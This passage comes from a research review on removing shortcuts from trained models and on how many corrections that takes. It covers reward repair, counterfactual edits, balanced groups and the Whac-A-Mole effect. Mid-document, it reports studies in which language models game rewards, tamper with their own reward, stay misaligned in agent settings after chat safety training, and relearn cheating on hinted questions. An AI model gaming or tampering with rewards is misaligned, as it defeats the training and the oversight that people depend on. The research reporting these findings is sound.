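The correction minimises a loss with three parts:

preference loss + λ₁ × (average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs the proxy ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average of g(preferred run)² over pairs it ranks wrongly),

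where g(A) is the total correction to run A. The preference loss is low when the repaired reward ranks runs as people do. The second part discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The third part discourages raising the reward of the preferred run, so g has to lower the reward of the other one. In practice, λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of pairs the proxy ranks correctly, so they shrink as the data grow.

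Suppose the proxy gives an exploiting run 10 points and a reference run 4, but people prefer the reference run. Either adding 7 points to the reference run or subtracting 7 from the exploiting run would reverse the order. The third part of the loss penalizes the addition, so the correction mostly subtracts points.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with known exploits. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the preferences.

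| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | What the agent does | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water all the tomatoes in a small grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 19² = 361 |
| Control self-driving cars joining a motorway | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Blocks the slip road | 19² = 361 |
| Give insulin to a simulated diabetes patient | Rewards low cost, not health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 39² = 1,521 |
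| Set pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 79² = 6,241 |

After two rounds of feedback, the repaired reward produced clearly better agents than any of the alternatives on three tasks. This took 722 preferences for the tomato task, 3,042 for the insulin task and 12,482 for the pandemic task. On the traffic task, it tied with the best alternative after 722 preferences. These totals overstate the amount of feedback because the same runs appear in many comparisons. In the tomato task, for example, the 361 preferences in a round compare only 38 different runs.

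One alternative used no preferences and trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Two others learned a reward from scratch, one with that penalty and one without. The last two learned a correction to the proxy using only the ordinary preference loss, again with and without the penalty. Over nine repetitions, Preference-Based Reward Repair did significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative did significantly better than it after the first preferences were collected.

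The two methods without the penalty selected the pairs of runs they were least certain how to rank, much as Tamkin and colleagues selected pictures their network was uncertain about. On the tomato task this worked badly. The method that corrected the proxy compared the agent's own runs, which all headed for the sprinkler, so choosing the most uncertain pairs was of little use. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way were preferred, so the correction raised the reward along that route, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. After 1,800 preferences, the method that started from scratch had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, and its agent stayed at a single plant.

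Choosing the right comparisons was not enough, because the same comparisons gave worse and less stable results on all four tasks with the ordinary preference loss. In the tomato task, the correction learned with that loss raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the agent neglected the others. The reference policy could be poor, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well. But the proxy reward had to contain some information about the task. With a random proxy, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task.

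In a simple example from the paper, the proxy ranks a wrong option first out of 1,000 and the best option second. A single comparison with the reference policy's choice pushes the wrong option down and leaves the best one on top, whereas comparing random pairs would take 500 attempts on average just to include the wrong option. But the method can stop too early. Once the agent beats the reference policy, people's preferences agree with the reward and give no reason to change the correction, even if a better option exists. Likewise, with error-free preferences and some further assumptions, the paper guarantees only that an agent whose behaviour has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy.

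Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well agents did on the true reward. That score rises when an exploit disappears, but it doesn't show whether the repaired reward still contains others. They got some indication by training new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than in the repair rounds. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually got worse in the insulin task, possibly because the agent reached situations that none of the comparisons covered. The researchers recommend training new agents for only as long as in the repair rounds, so the repair doesn't meet the strictest standard of removal.

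### Correcting only the shortcuts a model uses

A cue can predict the label in the training data without the model relying on it, and corrections aimed at such a cue are wasted. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) screens text classifiers for the cues they rely on. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that detects it. A statistical test keeps the patterns that accompany a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Language models then rewrite some of the texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning. If this lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label, the classifier was using the pattern.

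Ten patterns in MultiNLI's sentence pairs passed the statistical test. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, yet neither model relied on it. In two collections of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that could be tested this way mattered.

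The same pieces of code can then replace hand-made group labels. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the shortcut is again to treat mentions of identities as signs of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava sorted the comments with their patterns and refitted BERT's last layer on balanced groups, using no human labels beyond those already in the training set. This raised worst-group accuracy, a measure of shortcut removal, from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

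Better selection accounted for part of the gain. When the researchers searched only for single telltale words and applied the same statistical test, they reached 68.2%. But the ranking depended on the correction method. When they trained the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model, single words did better than the UNMASK patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%. The UNMASK patterns reduced false alarms on harmless comments that mention an identity, but the classifier then missed more toxic comments aimed at the same groups.

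Last-layer retraining did not help on MultiNLI, which agrees with the weaker results there in earlier work. But a version of the method that uses the biased model raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test in which words shared by two sentences suggest the wrong answer.

UNMASK can find only patterns that someone could write as a simple test on the text, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. It also often removes several patterns in one rewrite, and the measured effect is then an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

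## The case that corrections fix only what they cover

Swapping the background behind a gull does not teach a classifier to ignore a watermark that appears in both pictures. On the sceptical view, the counts in the earlier sections therefore measure only how many corrections it takes to remove one known shortcut, and no number of corrections makes a model free of shortcuts in general.

Two kinds of failure could support this view. A model may keep using a shortcut after people correct it (lasting reliance), or the correction may work only in the situations it covered.

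### Two explanations for the same data

The strongest support for this view is a mathematical result about ordinary examples. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with two features, such as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, and a label with two possible values.

| What agrees with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
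| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Half the examples come from one source and half from another, but nobody has recorded which. Two explanations fit the table:

- The shape determines the label, with 25% errors. The colour is a shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- The colour determines the label, with 15% errors. The shape is a shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

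Both explanations give exactly the same four shares, including 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% for the top row. More examples would only measure those shares more precisely, so they can't show which feature will still work in a third source.

Lin and colleagues built both versions from pictures of digits and tested classifiers on a third source, where the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time. When shape was the core feature, EIIL, a method that estimates how to divide the examples into sources, scored 67.2% and ordinary training scored 14.5%. When colour was the core feature, EIIL scored 17.8% and ordinary training scored 80.1%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every source, scored 66.4% with shape as the core feature and 84.7% with colour, but it needed a record of each example's source.

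They also prove that this kind of data always has a rival explanation. For example, the Waterbirds training set would look the same if its labels described the background, with some mistakes, and someone had then picked a bird to match each label. People dismiss that explanation because they know what "waterbird" means.

The missing information can be small, though. Suppose a person who knows the task changes the colour of one digit and decides whether its label should change. The label stays the same if shape determines it and changes if colour does, so a single edit is enough to distinguish the two explanations. But that edit doesn't show whether another feature matters, such as the thickness of the strokes, and someone has to think of thickness before they can test it. Getting a network to follow the right rule can also take many more examples than identifying the rule, as the 240 counterexamples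 in Waterbirds showed.

Some recent methods reduce reliance on shortcuts without such help from people. Sun and Troitskii split the change that fine-tuning makes to a language model's weights into ranked components and discard the lowest-ranked ones. On CivilComments, this shrank the accuracy gap between groups up to fivefold and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that removed all misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and kept 98% of its performance on the coding task.

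Both results are consistent with the proof, because both methods add assumptions about how shortcuts differ from the rest of what a model learns. Sun and Troitskii's method depends on the shortcut lying in the low-ranked components. The other method identifies shortcuts more accurately when the task is complex and the shortcut is strong.

### What edited examples cover

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones, and negative ones as positive, without unnecessary changes. An edit took about five minutes, so the 1,707 edits in the training set took about 140 hours. The researchers also collected a spare rewrite of each review, which brings the total to about 280 hours.

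An edited review shares most of its words with the original but has the opposite label. A simple classifier had treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Editors left such words alone, so the words appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted the label.

The table shows the accuracy of BERT and an LSTM on original and edited test reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of text network, and this one started from random weights.

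| Training reviews | LSTM, original | LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

On edited reviews, 1,700 edits improved both networks more than 17,300 extra ordinary labels did. Part of this gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But the edits also helped on text from elsewhere, as BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews was 85.1% with them and 80.0% with the same number of unedited reviews.

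This counts against the strongest form of the sceptical view, because the editors did not have to identify "horror" as a shortcut. In principle, an edit that changes only the core feature covers every cue the editor leaves alone, including cues nobody has noticed. Joshi and He (2021) prove this for a simple linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showing that the trained model gives the shortcuts no weight if the edits change all the core features.

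When editors change only some of the core features, the others look just like shortcuts, because they too stay the same while the label changes. In Joshi and He's model, if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core features' combined strength, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them.

Joshi and He tested this on natural language inference. If a true statement says that two children are eating something, an editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". They sorted edited sentence pairs by the type of edit and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones. They trained the comparison model on a similar number of unedited pairs.

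| Trained on | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation | Tested on quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% | 71.3% |

Training on word swaps or insertions alone helped on new edits of the same type but hurt on the other types shown. Phrase replacements, a broader category, transferred better. Joshi and He found that mixing in more types of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI even when the total stayed at 1,400 pairs.

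Collecting more edits did not supply enough variety. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary pairs gave better accuracy on MultiNLI than edited ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, also found that edited pairs had no advantage over a similar number of ordinary ones.

The losses in the table suggest that the corrections were narrow. The models learned to use the core features that editors had changed and made little use of the rest. The edits also strengthened a shortcut, because negation words accompanied contradictions even more often in the edited pairs than in the originals. On a test where this cue misleads, models trained on ordinary pairs had 57.5% accuracy, while those trained on edited pairs had 49.6%.

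### Good behaviour in one setting only

Corrections can also fail to carry over from one situation to another. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that let them game their rewards, starting with flattery. Some models went on to tamper with the reward itself. Retraining them not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not end it. Because the retraining covered only the early tasks, the experiment doesn't show that correcting the tampering directly would have failed.

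Anthropic researchers reported a similar result in the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, with a model that had learned to game real coding tasks. According to the abstract, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well on chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. In notes on the paper, chrisg777 writes that the misbehaviour went away once the researchers added agent tasks to the safety training, but cautions that this brought the training closer to the tests. Even so, the result suggests that the misbehaviour persisted more because the earlier training didn't cover agent tasks than because it resisted correction.

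Changing the kind of feedback doesn't reliably help. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns, such as a date in the correct answers, in the training data of three Llama models. They compared fine-tuning on correct answers with direct preference optimization and Kahneman-Tversky optimization, two methods that learn from judgements of good and bad answers.

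On several document question-answering tasks, fine-tuning on correct answers often scored 40% to 48%, while the other two methods scored 30% to 34%. On arithmetic problems, the other two did better. Planting the pattern in 90% of the data instead of 10% lowered accuracy on some tasks and made little difference or helped on others. The study tested how well models withstand flawed training data and did not try to remove a shortcut afterwards. But it suggests that people who correct a model with preferences have to watch for accidental patterns, as editors do.

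### Cues that partly matter

Complete removal is the wrong goal for some cues because they affect the correct answer. For example, only the word "not" makes "The differential will not grow" contradict a statement that the differential compounds over time. By contrast, replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a film review leaves the verdict unchanged.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities:

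- The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the cue in an example would change its correct label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name is low in both necessity and sufficiency. Negation has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should use it, but only together with the rest of the sentence.

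This undermines the test of altering the cue and checking whether the answer changes. If someone deletes "not" and the model changes its answer, the new answer may be correct. Researchers can instead use examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer. For sentence pairs that share most of their words without one following from the other, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on HANS and 93.6% on MultiNLI. But HANS also uses grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so the lower score on HANS doesn't measure reliance on the shortcut alone.

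Joshi and colleagues also compared word overlap with an irrelevant cue, a "!!" added to some sentences. They measured how easily a simple classifier could read each cue from the network's features. Training on balanced data reduced this measure from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks but barely changed it for word overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6. Erasing word overlap from the features greatly reduced accuracy on the rare cases, while erasing the exclamation marks did little harm. Finding a cue in a corrected network therefore does not by itself show that the network still misuses it.

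### Side effects of deleting a feature

Deleting a cue can lower accuracy even when the cue adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using a linear model and a single training example. The right answer is 2a + 2b + 2c, where a, b and c are core features, and the shortcut is s = a + 2b − 2c. In the training example, a is 1 and b and c are 0, so s is 1 and the answer is 2.

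Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Without the shortcut, the model learns 2a. With the shortcut, it learns a + s, which equals 2a + 2b − 2c. The shortcut happens to give the right weight to b, which was zero in training, and the wrong weight to c. Deleting the shortcut therefore makes predictions worse when b varies and better when c varies.

Khani and Liang found a similar split on CelebA, where the task was to detect lipstick and the shortcut was the presence of earrings.

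| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the earring information raised worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of success, by almost 26 points, but it lowered accuracy for the groups that make up 68% of the photographs. Khani and Liang recovered most of the loss in average accuracy without more human labels. They used the original network to label 50,000 more photographs and added these to the training data for a network without the earring information. This raised average accuracy to 83.2%.

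*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing bias in ten language models and found that reducing one kind, such as gender bias, often affected others, sometimes making them worse.

Many deletion methods first train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the cue from the network's features, and then delete whatever the probe uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that when the cue and the label are correlated, the probe may also use core features, even if the cue's own features would be enough. The method may then delete core features along with the cue.

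Suppose a network has one feature for profession and one for gender, and predicts profession from the sign of the profession feature alone. A probe for gender learns the combination 0.6 × profession + 0.8 × gender. Deleting that combination to remove gender turns a person with values (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and a person with values (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). Both people have the same profession, but the network now misclassifies the first because of gender, which had no effect on its predictions before the deletion.

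Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the cue, so a sound method should have changed nothing. Instead, repeated deletion reduced accuracy on MultiNLI to chance whenever the cue and the label were correlated. On artificial text, stopping as soon as accuracy dropped could leave the classifier more dependent on the cue than it was at the start. The researchers suggest edited examples as an alternative, if the edits are diverse enough.

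### Whether a removed behaviour comes back

Lubana and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data can leave a network still dependent on a cue. A correction can also stop the behaviour but leave behind what the model needs to resume it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the other rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a given text. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

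Suppressing the behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the underlying representation took time proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression takes 10 times as long and losing the representation takes 100 times as long. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which a model behaves well but still has the old representation.

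What remains in a model after a skill is removed can restore the skill quickly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers taught chess models to respond to check and then removed the skill by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen examples. When training resumed without examples of how to respond to check, the models' competence rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps. In models that had never learned the skill, competence changed by less than 0.03.

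*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring back deleted text, especially if the new sentences have a similar structure. Both studies show that deletion can be shallow, but neither tests a shortcut that people removed with counterexamples.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to follow hints pointing to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen the answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions that paired misleading hints with sound reasoning and the right answer. On questions the models could answer without a hint, the rate at which hints misled them fell from 70.3% to 5.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 71.9% to 3.9% for Qwen3-4B. Both final rates were lower than before the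 models learned to cheat (26.1% and 19.8%).

To see whether the cheating would return, He and colleagues trained the corrected models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. They report that after ordinary fine-tuning, the cheating was often easy to reactivate. Their method, PEARL, starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering, so the corrections also cover answers that have already begun to go wrong. PEARL reduced the cheating rates to 2.0% and 1.6%, and in most settings it was the method after which the cheating returned least.

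In one exception, a simple correction, ordinary fine-tuning on questions with hints, held up better than PEARL when Qwen3-4B went through a lot more training on cheating. PEARL helped most with models that misbehaved after training on insecure code, where there was no single cue to correct.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on artificial documents to give it a belief that should have stopped reward gaming from leading to wider misalignment. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but learning to game rewards still made it more misaligned.

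*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a more durable result for cases where training one behaviour brings out another. The researchers used 1,000 generated question-and-answer pairs to suppress the second behaviour before training the first, and the second then appeared in 0% of answers. To generate those pairs, they had to know which behaviour would emerge.

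## How the cost grows with the number of shortcuts

If corrections remove only the shortcuts they vary, a model with ten shortcuts might need ten times as many corrections as a model with one. In theory, the number of corrections can stay constant as shortcuts are added, grow in proportion to them, or double with each new one. The growth rate depends on how the learner uses its examples and on whether people have to find counterexamples or can make them.

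### One correction for all of them, or one for each

A learner needs the fewest corrections when it considers only rules of the form "all of these must hold". Suppose every rule requires a waterbird and may also require any of 20 irrelevant cues, such as water, reeds or a watermark. That makes 2²⁰ rules, just over a million. One picture of a waterbird with none of the 20 cues rules out every rule that requires any of them, leaving only the right rule. The teaching dimension of that rule, the size of its smallest teaching set, is therefore 1 however many cues there are. Cakmak and Thomaz's smallest teaching set used the same idea, with one face that reversed all 14 irrelevant features at once.

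Shortcuts that never occur together take many more corrections to remove. Suppose a model may go wrong on any of N watermarks, and no picture has more than one of them. If the model treats each watermark separately, a correction on one gives it no information about the others, so removing all the faults takes N corrections. If it uses one feature for all watermarks, a single correction could change its response to every one of them.

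A linear learner needs a different kind of example for each shortcut, unless the teacher knows its weights. For example, the ridge learner from earlier might have two shortcuts, with weights of 2 and 1. A person corrects it with pictures that have no bird, a value of 1 for both shortcuts, and an honest label of 0. These pictures only constrain the two weights to add up to zero. With enough copies, the weights approach 0.5 and −0.5, so the shortcuts cancel when they appear together but still affect the score when they appear apart. Adding pictures that contain only one of the shortcuts brings both weights to zero.

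In general, k shortcuts need k independent examples, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The ridge learner needed 25 copies of an honest example to get one shortcut below 1% of its original weight, so correcting four such shortcuts one at a time would take 100. People who correct a network seldom know its weights, but a teacher who knew that two shortcuts had weights of 2 and 1 could correct both with a single kind of picture, with shortcut values of 2 and 1, because the whole change then lies in one direction.

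People can also vary the shortcuts at random instead of planning each example. Alavi analyses this for a linear classifier that, like a support vector machine, has the widest possible margin. Its weights on the edited shortcuts fall to zero if the pictures can be mixed so that those shortcuts cancel out. Two pictures can do this if every shortcut in one is reversed in the other. About four random edits per shortcut are almost always enough. The chance of failure is at most 1.8% for 4 shortcuts and 16 edits, and at most 0.2% for 8 shortcuts and 32 edits.

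That result assumes error-free training data, a core feature that always predicts the label, and a classifier that can't memorise individual pictures. The network trained on Waterbirds did memorise them.

### Counting sources instead of corrections

Some researchers count sources of data, such as hospitals, instead of individual examples. The core feature relates to the label in the same way in every source, while the shortcuts' relationship to the label varies between sources, so a learner can distinguish the core feature from the shortcuts by comparing sources. Someone has to record where each example came from, but doesn't have to name the shortcuts.

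Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many sources invariant risk minimisation, the method from Lin and colleagues' digit experiments, needs to avoid relying on shortcuts. The analysis allows unlimited examples from every source, so the number of sources is the only limit. If the model is linear and the shortcut features have d dimensions, the method finds the right classifier with more than d sources. With d or fewer, its solution relies on shortcuts, and some classifier that uses only shortcuts has a lower training error than the right one.

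The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some classifiers get nearly the best possible training result and behave almost exactly like the right classifier on the training sources, but use the shortcuts on sources that differ enough from those. If a new source reverses the shortcuts, such a classifier gets almost every example wrong. To prevent this, the training sources have to cover nearly every situation where the model might be used.

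A different method can greatly reduce the number of sources needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022) compares how features vary within each label across a small group of sources. It keeps the largest set of features that vary in the same way in all of them, discards the rest, and repeats this with new sources. A shortcut may match across one group by chance but is unlikely to match across the next, so each round removes about half or more of the remaining shortcut dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, ten rounds of halving leave one, whereas invariant risk minimisation could need 1,025 sources. The number of sources per round hardly depends on the number of dimensions.

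The saving depends on the sources differing from one another randomly enough. Chen and colleagues also describe a method that needs only a fixed number of sources, but they call it extremely brittle because it exploits details of their mathematical model. The standard collections they mention have four to six sources, probably far fewer than the number of ways the pictures differ. A source also takes more work to collect than a correction, since it may consist of thousands of scans from another hospital.

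### Why balanced groups run out

Many methods that need only a few hundred labels fit the last layer to equal numbers of examples from every group. One two-valued shortcut and two labels make four groups, and each additional two-valued shortcut doubles that number. Pictures in which every shortcut points to the wrong answer also become much rarer as shortcuts are added. The table assumes that each shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others, and that a balanced set contains 133 pictures per group, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' work on Waterbirds.

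| Shortcuts | Groups | Size of balanced set | Share of pictures in which all shortcuts are wrong | Pictures to search, on average, to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 532 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,064 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 4 | 32 | 4,256 | 0.000625% | 160,000 |
| 8 | 512 | 68,096 | 0.0000000039% | 26 billion |

Finding pictures for every group is a bigger problem than the total size of the balanced set. For four shortcuts, the balanced set still needs fewer pictures than the Waterbirds training set contains, but any ordinary collection would have almost no pictures in most of the groups.

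In UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, very few training pictures contradict both. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built it by pasting cars onto street or country backgrounds and adding another object beside each car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. City cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants, and country cars in places like forest roads, next to animals like cows. The background and the added object each match the label in 95% of the training pictures. The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), lists 4,000 training pictures per class, so only about 10 city cars and 10 country cars have both the wrong background and the wrong object.

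One of the methods tested on UrbanCars cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Balancing the backgrounds alone leaves about 800 pictures, and the resulting model was 92.6% accurate on data like the training set. Balancing the objects as well leaves about 80, and accuracy fell to 71.1%. The method removed most of the reliance on both shortcuts, but it left too few pictures for the model to learn the cars well.

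Editing photographs avoids this shortage. Someone who can swap backgrounds and objects separately needs two kinds of edit for UrbanCars instead of eight collections of photographs. Each further shortcut adds one kind of edit, so the work grows in proportion to the number of shortcuts, as long as the edits don't change the right answer.

### The Whac-A-Mole effect

Li and colleagues found that correcting one shortcut often made a model less accurate when a different shortcut gave the wrong answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to accuracy on data like the training set.

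| Shortcut labels used | Method | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Background | Equal groups | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Object | Equal groups | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | Last-layer retraining | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
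| Both | Equal groups | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the objects made the model lose 60 points when only the background was wrong, four times the loss after ordinary training. Yet every correction of a single shortcut improved accuracy on the hardest pictures, where both shortcuts were wrong. Someone who looked only at worst-group accuracy would see an improvement and miss the new background errors. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a separate gap for each shortcut.

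Methods that guess the shortcut labels also reduced one shortcut while strengthening another, because networks learn different shortcuts at different times. After one epoch of training on UrbanCars, a network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. EIIL uses an early copy of the network to divide the examples. With the copy from the first epoch, it corrected mainly the background, and the accuracy lost to a wrong object rose from 11.2 to 24.7 points. With the copy from the second epoch, it corrected mainly the object, and the accuracy lost to a wrong background rose from 15.3 to 21.5 points.

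The effect also appeared with shortcuts that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, a ResNet-50's accuracy across all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. In a separate test, they retrained only the last layer. The watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary retraining, and by 36 points after retraining on pictures with either altered textures or altered backgrounds. Those edits left the watermark in place and may have made it stand out more.

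Their solution, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and another for unedited pictures. An additional layer estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the other layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points without shortcut labels for individual training pictures. But someone still has to list the shortcuts and provide an edit for each, so the preparation work grows with the number of shortcuts.

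Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MiMu* that shortcuts can also weaken one another. They trained image models on photographs with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks or both, and tested them on pictures in which those cues were random. Models trained with only informative backgrounds did worst, those with only informative watermarks did best, and those with both were in between, which suggests that the watermark somewhat reduced reliance on the background. Removing a weak shortcut could therefore leave a model more dependent on a strong one.

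Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this without listing the shortcuts. Their method penalises overconfident mistakes and hides random parts of the input from the network's attention during training, so that the network can't depend on one region. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar text and images. The method uses no corrections aimed at a particular cue, so there is no count to compare with the others.

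### When the core feature outweighs the rest

Alavi gives a mathematical explanation of the Whac-A-Mole effect, which also shows how many shortcuts people can safely leave alone. The model has one core feature and several shortcuts, each of which agrees with the label a certain share of the time, independently of the others. Covering a shortcut means editing every training picture so that the shortcut takes a random value. Logistic regression with unlimited data then gives each uncovered feature a contribution of

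log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of training pictures in which the feature agrees with the label. This quantity is called the log-odds. A covered shortcut has p = 0.5 and contributes nothing. Alavi calls the contribution the feature's salience.

Suppose the bird agrees with the label 95% of the time, the background 90%, a watermark 85%, a border 75% and a colour tint 60%. Their contributions are 2.9, 2.2, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4. The worst group is the pictures in which every uncovered shortcut is wrong, and the model classifies them correctly only if the bird's contribution is larger than the combined contributions of those shortcuts.

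| Covered shortcuts | Bird | Uncovered shortcuts together | Score of the right answer in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 5.4 | −2.5 |
| Background | 2.9 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
| Background and watermark | 2.9 | 1.5 | +1.4 |
| Background and tint | 2.9 | 2.8 | +0.1 |
| Border and tint | 2.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |

Covering the background and the watermark is enough, even though the border and the tint keep all their weight. Covering one shortcut is not enough, because the bird can't outweigh the other three even when the strongest is covered. Covering the border and the tint instead would take just as much work but leave the worst group wrong. The smallest sufficient set always contains the strongest shortcuts, added from strongest to weakest until the bird outweighs those left uncovered.

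The same numbers produce the Whac-A-Mole effect. When a picture's background is right but its watermark, border and tint are wrong, the right answer scores 2.9 + 2.2 − 3.2 = 1.9 before any correction. Covering the background takes away its 2.2 points and leaves −0.3, so the model now gets wrong a group of pictures it used to get right. It fails on them because it has lost a shortcut that pointed to the right answer, not because it relies more on the watermark.

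In Alavi's version for classifiers with the widest margin, correcting one shortcut increases the weights on the remaining shortcuts and the core feature by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same. A wider gap after a correction therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on another shortcut, which is how the effect is usually described. The worst group can only gain from further coverage, which agrees with the UrbanCars results for pictures in which both shortcuts are wrong.

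The number of shortcuts people must cover depends on how strong the shortcuts are as well as how many there are. With the same bird, a model can have up to seven uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label 60% of the time, but only two that agree 75% of the time. A shortcut as reliable as the bird must be covered even if it is the only one. If a model has many equally strong shortcuts, people can leave a fixed number uncovered but must cover every additional one.

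Corrections that leave some shortcuts uncovered meet only the weakest standard of removal, because the border and the tint still affect the score. The stricter standards require corrections that cover every shortcut.

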